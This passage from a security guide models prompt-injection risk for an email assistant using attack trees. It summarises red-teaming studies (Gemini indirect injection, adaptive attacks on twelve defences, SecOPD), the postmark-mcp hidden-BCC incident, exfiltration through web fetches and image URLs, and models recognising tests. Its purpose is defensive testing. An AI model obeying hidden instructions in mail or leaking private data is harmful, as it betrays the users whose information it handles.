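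Answering the Trail of Bits questions shows this. The connector is a new component that creates connections in both directions between the model and the open web. It adds attackers, since anyone who runs a website can now put text in front of the model without knowing the user's email address. It also breaks the threat model's assumption that nothing leaves the mailbox until the user has confirmed it.

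The team therefore redraws the tree. The old route, by email, keeps its value of 0.001. On the new route no control covers the outbound step, so its value is 1.0:

1.0 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.02

The two routes are alternatives, but the OR formula for independent steps doesn't apply because the routes share every step up to the point where the model obeys. After that, the web route always works, so the email route adds nothing. The value at the root rises from 0.001 to 0.02.

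Over 50 hostile emails, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 5% to about 64%, again assuming independent attempts. If an attacker sends one email to each of 10,000 users, the organisation should expect about 200 leaks instead of ten. The confirmation step still works on outgoing mail, but an attacker can now bypass it, which has the same effect as switching it off.

The regression suite would have missed all this, because every stored test would give its old result even though the system had become 20 times easier to steal from. The filter and the confirmation step would still stop the same share of attacks. The test of whether the model obeys checks only outgoing email for the planted number, so it would record a failed attack if the model put the number in a web address.

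Two values in the new tree need care. The 0.20 comes from instructions to send mail, and the model may be more likely to follow an instruction to fetch a page than one to write to a stranger. The new leaf should therefore start as an estimate with no date of evidence. The 0.02 covers only instructions in the email itself. An attacker could send an innocent-looking email with a link and put the instructions on the linked page, which the mail filter never checks. That route needs its own branch, which the example leaves out to keep to one number.

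### Newer models are not always safer

A supplier's new model may resist attacks less well than the old one. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested for this in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, using eight models, two from each of four developers.

Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts that sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and half combined text with an image. Ford and colleagues gave all the prompts to four models and later to their successors. People who didn't know which model had answered rated the 5,808 answers for harm on a five-point scale, producing 82,256 ratings. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that got a harmful answer.

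| Developer | Older model | Success rate | Newer model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.19 | GPT-5 | 0.27 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.09 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 0.62 | Pixtral Large | 0.55 |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 0.39 | Qwen Omni | 0.34 |

Attacks succeeded more often against the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and less often against those from Mistral and Alibaba. OpenAI's increase came from attacks with images, whose success rate rose from 0.09 to 0.27, while the rate for text-only attacks fell from 0.30 to 0.26. A team that tested only with text would have concluded that GPT-5 was slightly safer.

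These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives different ones for the older models. There, GPT-4o's rate is 0.067 with images and 0.043 with text alone, so GPT-5 does much worse on both. The main text's figures for Qwen VL Plus leave almost no difference between the two Alibaba models. The rise for OpenAI and Anthropic appears in both sets of figures, so it is the firmest result, though its size is uncertain.

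Some of the difference may also come from the raters, since seventeen people rated the older models' answers and twelve rated the newer ones. Ford and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for this, but its fit did not fully converge. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also refused fewer requests outright, which may explain part of the rise.

The study also tests a different attack from the one that threatens the assistant. The red teamers asked the models directly for harmful help, whereas the outsider in the example hides instructions in someone else's mail. A model could get worse at refusing harmful requests while getting better at ignoring hidden instructions, so the study gives no value for the "model obeys" leaf. Its results are also weak evidence about current models, since all eight it tested have been out for a year or more. It does show that an upgrade can make a model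 easier to attack, which is reason enough to test each new version before using it. The test should include images if the new version can read them, because a hostile instruction in a picture might pass a filter that checks only text.

### Changes that nobody announces

The procedure above works only if the team hears about the change. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, uses "drift" to mean changes that move a system away from its intended and assessed state. An outside supplier can cause drift without telling the organisation.

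This happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a connector that let AI assistants send email through a service called Postmark. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI assistants to outside tools, and was published on npm, a public library of software packages. According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the problem, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to the connector's developer.

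Other sources support the main facts. Postmark confirmed the hidden copies and said it had no part in the package, which impersonated it. A public database entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version, and The Hacker News (2025) dates that version's release to 17 September.

Koi writes that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) puts this package's first upload on 15 September, only two days before the hostile version. The scale is less clear. Koi's figure of about 300 affected organisations is a guess that assumes a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, while Paubox, an email company, gives 1,643 downloads in total. Checking the publisher would have exposed the package at the start, because Postmark had never released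 its connector on npm. But a team that skipped that check could have reviewed the code on 16 September, found nothing wrong, and received the hostile version by automatic update the next day.

Suppose the assistant had used this package as its mail tool. The user asks for a reply to a colleague and the model writes one. The confirmation screen shows the right text and recipient, so the user approves, and then the tool adds the hidden recipient. There was no hostile email for the filter to catch, and nobody tricked the model, so the leak needs a separate branch below the root, with a value close to 1 for every message the user sends.

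A team can use several methods to catch changes like this, and each of them has gaps.

Pinning a model means asking the supplier for one exact version. Suppliers often offer a model under both a general name, which points to the latest version, and a dated name, which points to a fixed one. With the dated name, the team decides when to upgrade and can test first. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, and they may change their own filters around the model without changing its name. Running a small set of attacks every day can reveal such a change if the success rate shifts.

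A hash is a short code computed from a text or file, and even a one-character edit produces a different code. The team should hash tool descriptions because the model reads them to learn what each tool does, so anyone who can edit a description can give the model instructions. The team stores the hash when it approves the tool, and the connecting program blocks the tool if the hash no longer matches. Hashing the description would probably not have caught postmark-mcp, since Koi reports that nothing changed except the added line of code. A hash of the whole package would have caught it, as would a rule against automatic updates.

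If a connector runs on its supplier's computers, the team can't hash the code, so it has to watch what the connector does. For a mail tool, the team can send a test message every day and check the mail service's log to see who received it. With postmark-mcp, that log would have shown an extra recipient.

Permissions are easier to compare, because most systems can export them as a list. A nightly script can compare the current list with the one the team approved and report any difference. It would catch the calendar tool's new permission to invite guests, even if the administrator forgot to mention it.

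In *Detecting Security Posture Drift in AI-Driven Software Development via Continuous Threat Modeling*, a talk at USENIX Security 2026, Ravindra proposes comparing whole threat models from before and after each change. A program derives each model from the system's code, infrastructure and settings, then reports differences in the points open to attack, trust boundaries, privileges and flows of sensitive data. Ravindra is concerned with AI tools that write code faster than people can review it. Such code may move a trust boundary without containing any known type of flaw. In the abstract, Ravindra offers real examples but no detection rates.

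This method would probably detect the assistant's web connector, which appears in the code as a new external connection, but it would not detect a supplier replacing the model without changing its name. It also needs a program that gives the same result each time it reads the same code. If a language model writes the trees, as in ThreatForest, two runs may differ even when the system hasn't changed, and people will soon ignore the reports. Comparing plain lists of components, connections and permissions avoids most of that problem.

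### Changes with legal consequences

Some changes also oblige an organisation to inform its customers or repeat a formal assessment. The United States and the European Union use different criteria to decide which changes do.

FedRAMP has long used a definition from the US standards agency NIST, in which a significant change is one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Cloud providers used to need the government's permission for many such changes, but FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) let them give notice instead. *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the current rules, which become compulsory for certified providers from January 2027, with a grace period. Providers must sort each significant change by type and record how they chose the type.

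| Type of change | Example | Notice to government customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal software patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, without exposing government data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects government data in a different way | At least 30 and again 10 business days before starting, then after finishing and after verification |

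A change that would move the whole service to a different certification level requires a new assessment. In an emergency, a provider can act first and supply the paperwork later.

If a provider sold the assistant to a US agency, the web connector would probably count as a transformative change, because it sends data to new places. A new model version would probably count as adaptive, so the agency might not hear about it until two weeks after it went into service. Two weeks is a long time to rely on an untested assumption about how the new model behaves, so an agency with its own threat model may want earlier notice in its contract.

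The EU's AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements (European Commission, *Article 3*). The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

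The text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require reassessment. Systems that continue learning in use are exempt from reassessment for changes the provider specified in advance. The Commission's copy of Article 43 does not yet include amendments from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that revised the AI Act, so providers need to check the current wording.

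Because so much depends on the initial assessment, Schnurr points out that a provider must decide strategically how broadly to write it. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but covers more of the later changes. Schnurr treats replacing a system's underlying model as a borderline case that depends on whether the provider anticipated the change. He also finds the Act poorly suited to AI systems that act through tools, because such a system may end up in a high-risk use that nobody chose. When he wrote, in June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification, and the high-risk rules were due to apply only from late 2027 or 2028.

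An ordinary mail assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act. In that case, adding the web connector would not count as a substantial modification, even though it makes a leak 20 times more likely.

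## Testing the controls

Three things can be wrong with a control, and each needs its own test. The control may be missing or switched off, it may let known attacks through, or it may stop every known attack but still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

| Question | Test | For the assistant's mail filter | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the control present and switched on? | Presence check | Send a harmless message that the filter must flag, and look for the alarm in the log | At every release, and daily in service |
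| Does it stop known attacks? | Static test | Replay the stored hostile emails several times each, and count those that raise no alarm | After every change |
| Does it stop an attacker who adapts? | Adaptive test | Show an attacker how the filter works and what it flags, and let them revise their emails until one passes or the budget runs out | Before launch, and after any change that could alter how the model or the control behaves |

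Controls go missing for ordinary reasons, such as a developer turning off the filter while debugging and forgetting to turn it back on, or an update resetting a setting. To check the confirmation step, the team can ask the connecting program to send a message that nobody has confirmed. Ordinary code decides whether to send it, so one attempt is enough for each route in the attack tree. The check has to cover every route, including the web connector, which bypasses the confirmation step.

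Google DeepMind measured how badly relying on static tests alone can go wrong. Doing so is tempting because adaptive tests require far more resources.

### The Gemini study

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests a situation very close to the example assistant's. A user asks Google's Gemini model to summarise the latest email, in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The conversation already contains private information, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if the model calls its tool for sending mail with the attacker's address as the recipient and the private number in the body. In a second scenario, the attacker shares a calendar event with the user, and the attack succeeds if the model writes the private number into the event's description.

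The attacker cannot see the conversation or change the user's request, so one attack text has to work across many conversations. Some attacks in the study use only the model's output. Others also use the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, which a real attacker can sometimes estimate.

For each scenario, Shi and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial conversations. They developed attacks on some of these and measured the attacks' success on 500 others. They assumed that the model always retrieves the hostile text, and tested it without the extra safeguards that surround it in Google's products.

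They automated four methods of attack:

- **Actor-Critic.** One model writes an attack, the target reports how probable the desired tool call was, and another model suggests improvements.
- **Beam Search.** A program adds random fragments of text to a plain request and keeps the ones that raise that probability. The results look like gibberish.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP).** A model writes several attacks, and a program develops those whose output comes closest to the desired tool call. This method needs only the target's output.
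- **Linear Generation.** A model rewrites successful attacks for new situations. It can produce thousands, and the team used them mainly as training material.

Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one of the first three methods succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks paired with safe responses. The team included the email tool in the training but left out the calendar tool, to test whether its effects would carry over to unfamiliar tools.

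The first test of the new model was a replay. The team took 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were absent from the training. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The training seemed to have worked, even for new tools. The team then developed fresh attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, with the passport number as the target:

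| Scenario | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (tool used in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (tool held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training lowered the average of the six rates from 89% to 42%, and the gibberish attacks almost stopped working. But an attacker can choose the method, and in the calendar scenario TAP still succeeded nearly every time. It needed 2,160 queries to the model, half as many as against Gemini 2.0.

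A team with only the replay result would have thought the new model far safer than it was. Attacks tuned to one model may depend on that model's quirks, so they can fail on a different model even if it is no more secure. The stored attacks had also all beaten Gemini 2.0, so their success rate could hardly rise on the new model. Most importantly, a replay cannot include the attacks that people will write after seeing the new model.

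The gap between 18% and 94.6% is partly because the 18% covers many attack texts, both effective and ineffective, while the 94.6% is for the most effective one. That one matters more for a security decision because an attacker can send the same text to everybody.

Adaptive attacks do not always succeed more often than replayed ones. Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three attack methods each. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as attacks developed without the defence and then replayed against it. In the other eight, the replayed attacks did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the attacking program a confusing signal to learn from without making the model much safer. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of test and record the higher attack success rate.

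Even the adaptive rates may understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because the team tested with the same attack methods it used to generate the training examples and considered only attacks that need one extra tool call.

### Twelve defences and 500 attackers

The problem found with Gemini also turned up across the research on defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of these had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

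The defences fell into four groups. Some add instructions to the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Some train the model on attacks, and some run a filter alongside it. The last group relies on a secret. MELON, for instance, runs the model a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call again, MELON attributes the call to the untrusted text rather than the user.

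All the attacks followed the same loop: propose an attempt, score the result, and use the most promising attempts to write the next ones. In the version for AI systems with tools, a language model wrote the new attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target. The table compares this search with a fixed attack on the same 80 tasks, for two of the models and seven of the defences.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
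|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

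The figures for Protect AI leave out some tasks that its filter made impossible for the attacker. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, with or without a defence, so its results could not be used to tell a good defence from a useless one. They also did not show that a search would succeed on three-quarters of the tasks when there was no defence.

Knowing the defence helped the attacker. On another model, Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON without any information about it. With full knowledge of how MELON works, the success rate rose to 95%, partly because the search wrote instructions that applied only during the first run. A team should therefore tell its testers how the controls work.

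The table also makes PIGuard look better than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. A filter that blocked every message would have a perfect security score, so any test of a filter needs to include harmless messages too.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the AI system's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text, then revise the text and try again. People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in all 29, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them.

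This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attacked each combination while the program had one run. Individual participants did less well. Of the three who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The competition still shows that a program's failure to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists. It also gives a team a reason to use several testers with different ideas instead of one expert.

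An adaptive test doesn't have to be large. When the search succeeded, it typically found its first working attack within about 110 queries, and often within 20. Most runs made little progress after 100 to 200 queries. A small team could run a search of that length for each new model version, and could also spend an afternoon trying to break its own controls by hand.

Nasr and colleagues did not test designs in which the system plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not work against these designs. Such designs belong with the pass-or-fail controls described earlier.

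### Results from 2026

The models in both studies are now old, and the best current ones resist far more attacks. Schneier on Security quotes a July comparison, based on a Gray Swan benchmark, in which an attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios.

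These are real improvements, though 15 attempts is a small number beside the 2,160 queries that TAP used against Gemini 2.5.

OpenAI's own figures look quite different from Gray Swan's. In an August update, the company reported average success rates for attacks hidden in material its GPT-5.6 models read through a tool, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

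| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | OpenAI's tests, average per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because one allows 15 attempts and the other counts single attempts. The order of the models is also reversed. Luna is the weakest of the three in Gray Swan's benchmark and the strongest in OpenAI's tests. An organisation choosing between them on security grounds would reach opposite conclusions depending on which figures it read.

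It also matters which kind of attack a low success rate applies to. Only about 0.05% of attacks succeeded when users themselves tried to override Sol's instructions, using attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red. The outsider in the example would use a hidden instruction, for which Sol's rate was 75 times higher. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to break its own safety rules, so this is little evidence of whether Astra would obey a stranger's email.

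The gap between static and adaptive results has not closed either. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, to ignore hidden instructions. During training, the model answers a request whose data contains an attack. An untouched copy of the model sees the same request without the attack and scores each piece of the answer. The training discourages any piece the copy would have been unlikely to write.

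The researchers compared their method with two older ones that judge each answer as a whole. They used three levels of attack. The static level replayed six fixed kinds of attack. The simple adaptive level adapted one kind to how Qwen separates instructions from data. At the strongest level, a program called PISmith trained a new attacking model against each defended model and had ten attempts at each task.

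| Training method | Static | Simple adaptive | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

Meta-SecAlign did better against the simple adaptive attack than against the static ones, but failed almost completely against PISmith. The word "adaptive" in a test report therefore means little unless the report also describes how the attacker adapted and how much effort that took.

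SecOPD's 9.0% is a large improvement, and the model's average performance on ordinary tasks stayed the same. But PISmith attacked only text tasks, in which success might mean getting the model to add an unwanted sentence. When Peng and colleagues tested tool use, they used a fixed attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time. Their results don't show how well SecOPD would hold up against an adaptive attacker trying to make the model send mail.

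### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the team attacks a control 60 times and never succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving for *p* gives

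*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 attempts, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 60 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 7.7%. No attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which gives a bound of about 2.3% if each scenario counts as one independent attempt.

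A bound of 5% applies to each attempt, and an attacker can make many. At a rate of 4.9%, an attacker who makes 60 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. By the definition of the bound, a clean test of *n* attempts cannot rule out that an attacker with *n* attempts would probably succeed, so a team has to make many more attempts than it expects from the attacker. The assistant's first tree gave an outsider about a 5% chance of a leak over 50 emails. To support that figure by attacking the complete assistant, the team would need about 2,900 attempts without a leak.

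Real attempts are often less independent than the formula assumes. If a tester sends one hostile email 300 times, they get a good estimate of how often that email succeeds but learn almost nothing about others. Sending 300 light rewordings of it is not much better. A team should report how many different attacks it used as well as how many attempts it made.

However large the sample, the bound covers only the kind of attack that the team sampled. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed on all 80 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate. The search then succeeded on 75% of the same tasks. The 3.7% bound was correct for the fixed attack, but any capable attacker would have switched to a different one.

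Nobody can test every possible attack. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate that there are around 10^250 possible texts of just 50 tokens, or word fragments. They suggest classifying attacks by how they work on the model, and they distinguish six mechanisms. An attacker can manipulate the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspection would notice it, the reason given for complying, the situation or role the text sets up, or the form of the model's answer.

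Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used benchmarks leave parts of the attack space untested. Participants in LLMail-Inject, a public competition that let them adapt their attacks, favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks undersample. Attackers may therefore use the very mechanisms that a benchmark misses.

The assistant's team could use the six mechanisms to plan its static test. If it tried 60 different attacks for each mechanism, 360 in total, and none succeeded, it could put an upper bound of about 5% on the success rate for each mechanism separately. That is more informative than a 1% bound from 300 versions of the same trick. The test still wouldn't cover attacks that combine mechanisms, as most do.

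The formula doesn't apply to an adaptive search, because each attempt depends on the last. If the search fails, the team should instead record how many queries the attacker made, how many hours it spent, and what it knew about the control. If the search succeeds, the team can measure the best attack's success rate by trying it, unchanged, on fresh conversations. Shi and colleagues did this with 500 test conversations, enough to measure a rate such as 94.6% to within about two percentage points.

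### One control or the whole system

A team can test the filter in isolation or send hostile emails to the complete assistant and see whether anything leaks. It needs both tests because each can miss problems that the other would find.

When an attack on the complete assistant fails, the team can't tell which control stopped it. The filter might have been off for weeks while the confirmation step alone blocked the attacks, and the team would find out only when a busy user approved a message that leaked data. The team can learn what each control contributes by attacking it in a test copy with the others switched off.

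But testing controls separately doesn't show how they work together. Shi and colleagues tried a defence that is easy to add, a warning at the end of the model's input against revealing private information. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against the specially trained Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% with both the training and the warning. Testing the trained model alone would have made the combined system look far more vulnerable than it was. The warning has a drawback for a mail assistant, since users sometimes want to send private information to people they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it suits their simple test scenarios and might do worse against attacks with several steps.

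Adding a control may not make a system any safer. When Nasr and colleagues put the PromptGuard filter in front of GPT-5 Mini, their search for attacks succeeded 75% of the time, the same rate as without the filter. They also found attacks that passed several filters at once.

Multiplying 95% upper bounds for separate controls does not give a 95% bound for the whole route. With three leaves, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all three are right could be as low as 85%. The team can start with stricter bounds for the leaves, but this requires more attempts. For a 98.3% bound on each leaf, it would need about 82 clean attempts per leaf instead of 60 to reach the same upper bound of 4.9%.

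### When a result doesn't count

A test can finish and still produce a meaningless number. Most of the causes are ordinary, and a short check can detect them.

| Fault | How it misleads | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong version | The result describes a model or prompt that is not in service | Save the version details that the system reports during the test |
| Control disabled in the test copy | The control looks useless | Run the presence check before and after the test |
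| Control disabled in service | The control looks effective, but users don't have it | Compare the settings of the test copy with those in service |
| Attack never arrived | A failed delivery looks like a successful defence | Confirm in the log that the model received the text |
| Model trained on the test attacks | The model has learned the test and may not resist anything else | Keep some attacks and tools out of all training |
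| Different attackers before and after | A change in skill looks like a change in the control | Give both versions the same attackers and the same budget |
| Faulty scoring | Successes count as failures, or the reverse | Have a person read a sample of both |

The competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows why results from different attackers are hard to compare. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. This difference does not establish that the defence weakened the model, because participants chose where to spend their effort and some may have reused a text that had already worked.

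Scoring errors are harder to notice, because the software reports a percentage whether or not the scoring is right. Peng and colleagues used a benchmark for text tasks that counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the answer, and they found this unreliable. For the assistant, a similar rule would count an attack as successful if the model warned the user, "This email tried to make me send your account number 4471", even though the team wants the model to give that warning. Peng and colleagues kept the word search as a first filter, then had two language models judge each remaining case three times. They counted a success only if all six answers agreed. That removes false alarms but may also discard some real successes, so the reported rates could be slightly low.

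Automated attackers exploit weak scoring rules as readily as weak controls. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, an attacking program could choose both the attack text and the words the target was supposed to produce. The program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it but revealed nothing about the defence. For this reason, the researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand.

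A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and advises reading such results alongside its findings on whether the model was aware of being tested. The warning is about tests of the model's own conduct, but it also applies to tests of prompt injection. A mailbox with three messages and an account holder called Test User is easy to recognise as a test, so the assistant's team should plant its made-up account number in a mailbox that looks like a real user's.

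The most useful safeguard is to run each attack with the control switched off as well. If the filter blocks an email that has no effect on the assistant even when the filter is off, the email was harmless, and blocking it doesn't show that the filter works. The team should count only attacks that work without the control. Attacks in a stored collection gradually stop working as models improve, so the team needs to repeat this check with each new model version and replace the ones that no longer work.

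## Putting test results back into the attack tree

When a test ends, the attack tree still holds its old values. The owner of the tested leaf has to update them, and the right update depends on the result.

| Result | Edit |
|---|---|
| A control failed | Raise the leaf's value |
| An attack used a route that is not in the tree | Add a branch, then search for similar routes |
| A control stopped every attack | Lower the value, but only for the kinds of attack in the test |
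| The test was invalid | Mark the leaf untested |
| Two controls failed on the same attacks | Replace the product of their values with a value measured on both together |

### Making the edits

When a control fails, the new value is the success rate from the static test or that of the best adaptive attack, whichever is higher.

A missing route usually has relatives. Suppose a tester gets the model to include an image in its answer to the user. The chat window loads the image from the tester's server without asking anyone, and the image's address carries the planted account number. The team adds a branch for this, then looks for other parts of the system that fetch web addresses on their own, such as link previews. The new branch would leave the root at 0.02, because the web connector already lets out everything that the model agrees to send. It would still matter, since removing the connector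 would no longer stop the leak. (The example continues with image loading switched off.)

It is easy to read too much into a passed test. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked an open model, Vicuna-7B, with harmful requests. When the model had no defences, a program that assembled prompts from a stock of 30 sentences succeeded on 74% of the requests. Adding a guard model, which classifies prompts and answers, cut that to 3%. But a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard, using a thirtieth of the search budget.

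A team that had run only the first attack would have entered 0.03 for the guard. Splitting such a leaf by kind of attack, with a separate value for each, is safer. A kind of attack that nobody has tried keeps its old estimate. The parent node takes the highest value, because the attacker chooses the method.

Invalid tests can be far enough out to be worse than no test. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Scoring rules of this type flag about 90% of real successes and about 30% of harmless answers. If an attack really succeeds 10% of the time, such a rule reports

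0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.36

and only a quarter of the reported successes are real. A team that knew both error rates could work back from 0.36 to 0.10. But *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that the reliability of automatic scoring depends mainly on the type of attack, so one correction will not suit a mixed batch. If the team kept the model's answers, it can score them again with a better rule. Otherwise the leaf stays untested.

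When a test runs on the wrong model version, the results may still be good evidence about the version that answered, so the team should file them under that version. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested Claude Opus 5 but got Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the version name recorded with each call.

### Updating a value with new results

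Suppose the team tests the "model obeys" leaf with 100 hidden instructions to fetch a web page, and the model obeys 20. This matches the team's estimate of 0.20, which now has a date of evidence. Then the supplier releases a new model, which obeys 30 out of 60 instructions. Entering 0.50 would discard the 100 earlier trials, but if the team pooled all 160, most of them would describe a model that is no longer in service.

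Beta-binomial updating is a standard way to combine the two. It starts from the fact that nobody knows the true success rate exactly. A Beta distribution is a curve over every possible rate from 0 to 1, higher where the rate is more plausible. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape, and in effect they count attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. The mean is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

and the curve narrows as the counts grow. *Hi3+3* (2020), which is about finding safe doses of a drug, treats Beta(*a*, *b*) as worth *a* + *b* trials. Beta(2, 8) and Beta(20, 80) both have a mean of 0.20, but the first is worth ten trials and the second a hundred.

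To add new results, the team adds the counts. After *s* more successes and *f* more failures, Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes

Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*)

This works because Bayes' rule multiplies two expressions of the same form, which adds their exponents. The first is the chance of seeing those results at a true rate of *p*, which is proportional to *p*^*s* (1 − *p*)^*f*. The second is the height of the curve at *p*, which is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1).

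When there is no earlier evidence, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses Beta(1, 1) as the starting distribution, which treats every success rate as equally plausible. Thirty successes in 60 attempts then give Beta(31, 31), with a mean of 0.50 and a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 0.38 and 0.62.

They recommend this range over the textbook one, which is the average plus or minus about two standard errors. In their simulations with 100 test items, the textbook 95% range contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When no attack succeeds, the textbook range shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the team were certain. The simple version of their recommended range assumes that test items are independent, so the range should be wider when many attacks are variants of one trick.

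### How much old evidence to keep

The result depends heavily on how much weight the earlier trials are given. The filter in the example doesn't use the assistant's model, so its value stays at 0.10. The web route still has no outbound control.

| Old trials count as | Before the new test | After it | Mean | 95% range | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trials | Beta(20, 80) | Beta(50, 110) | 0.31 | 0.24–0.39 | 0.031 |
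| 10 trials | Beta(2, 8) | Beta(32, 38) | 0.46 | 0.34–0.57 | 0.046 |
| Nothing | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(31, 31) | 0.50 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.050 |

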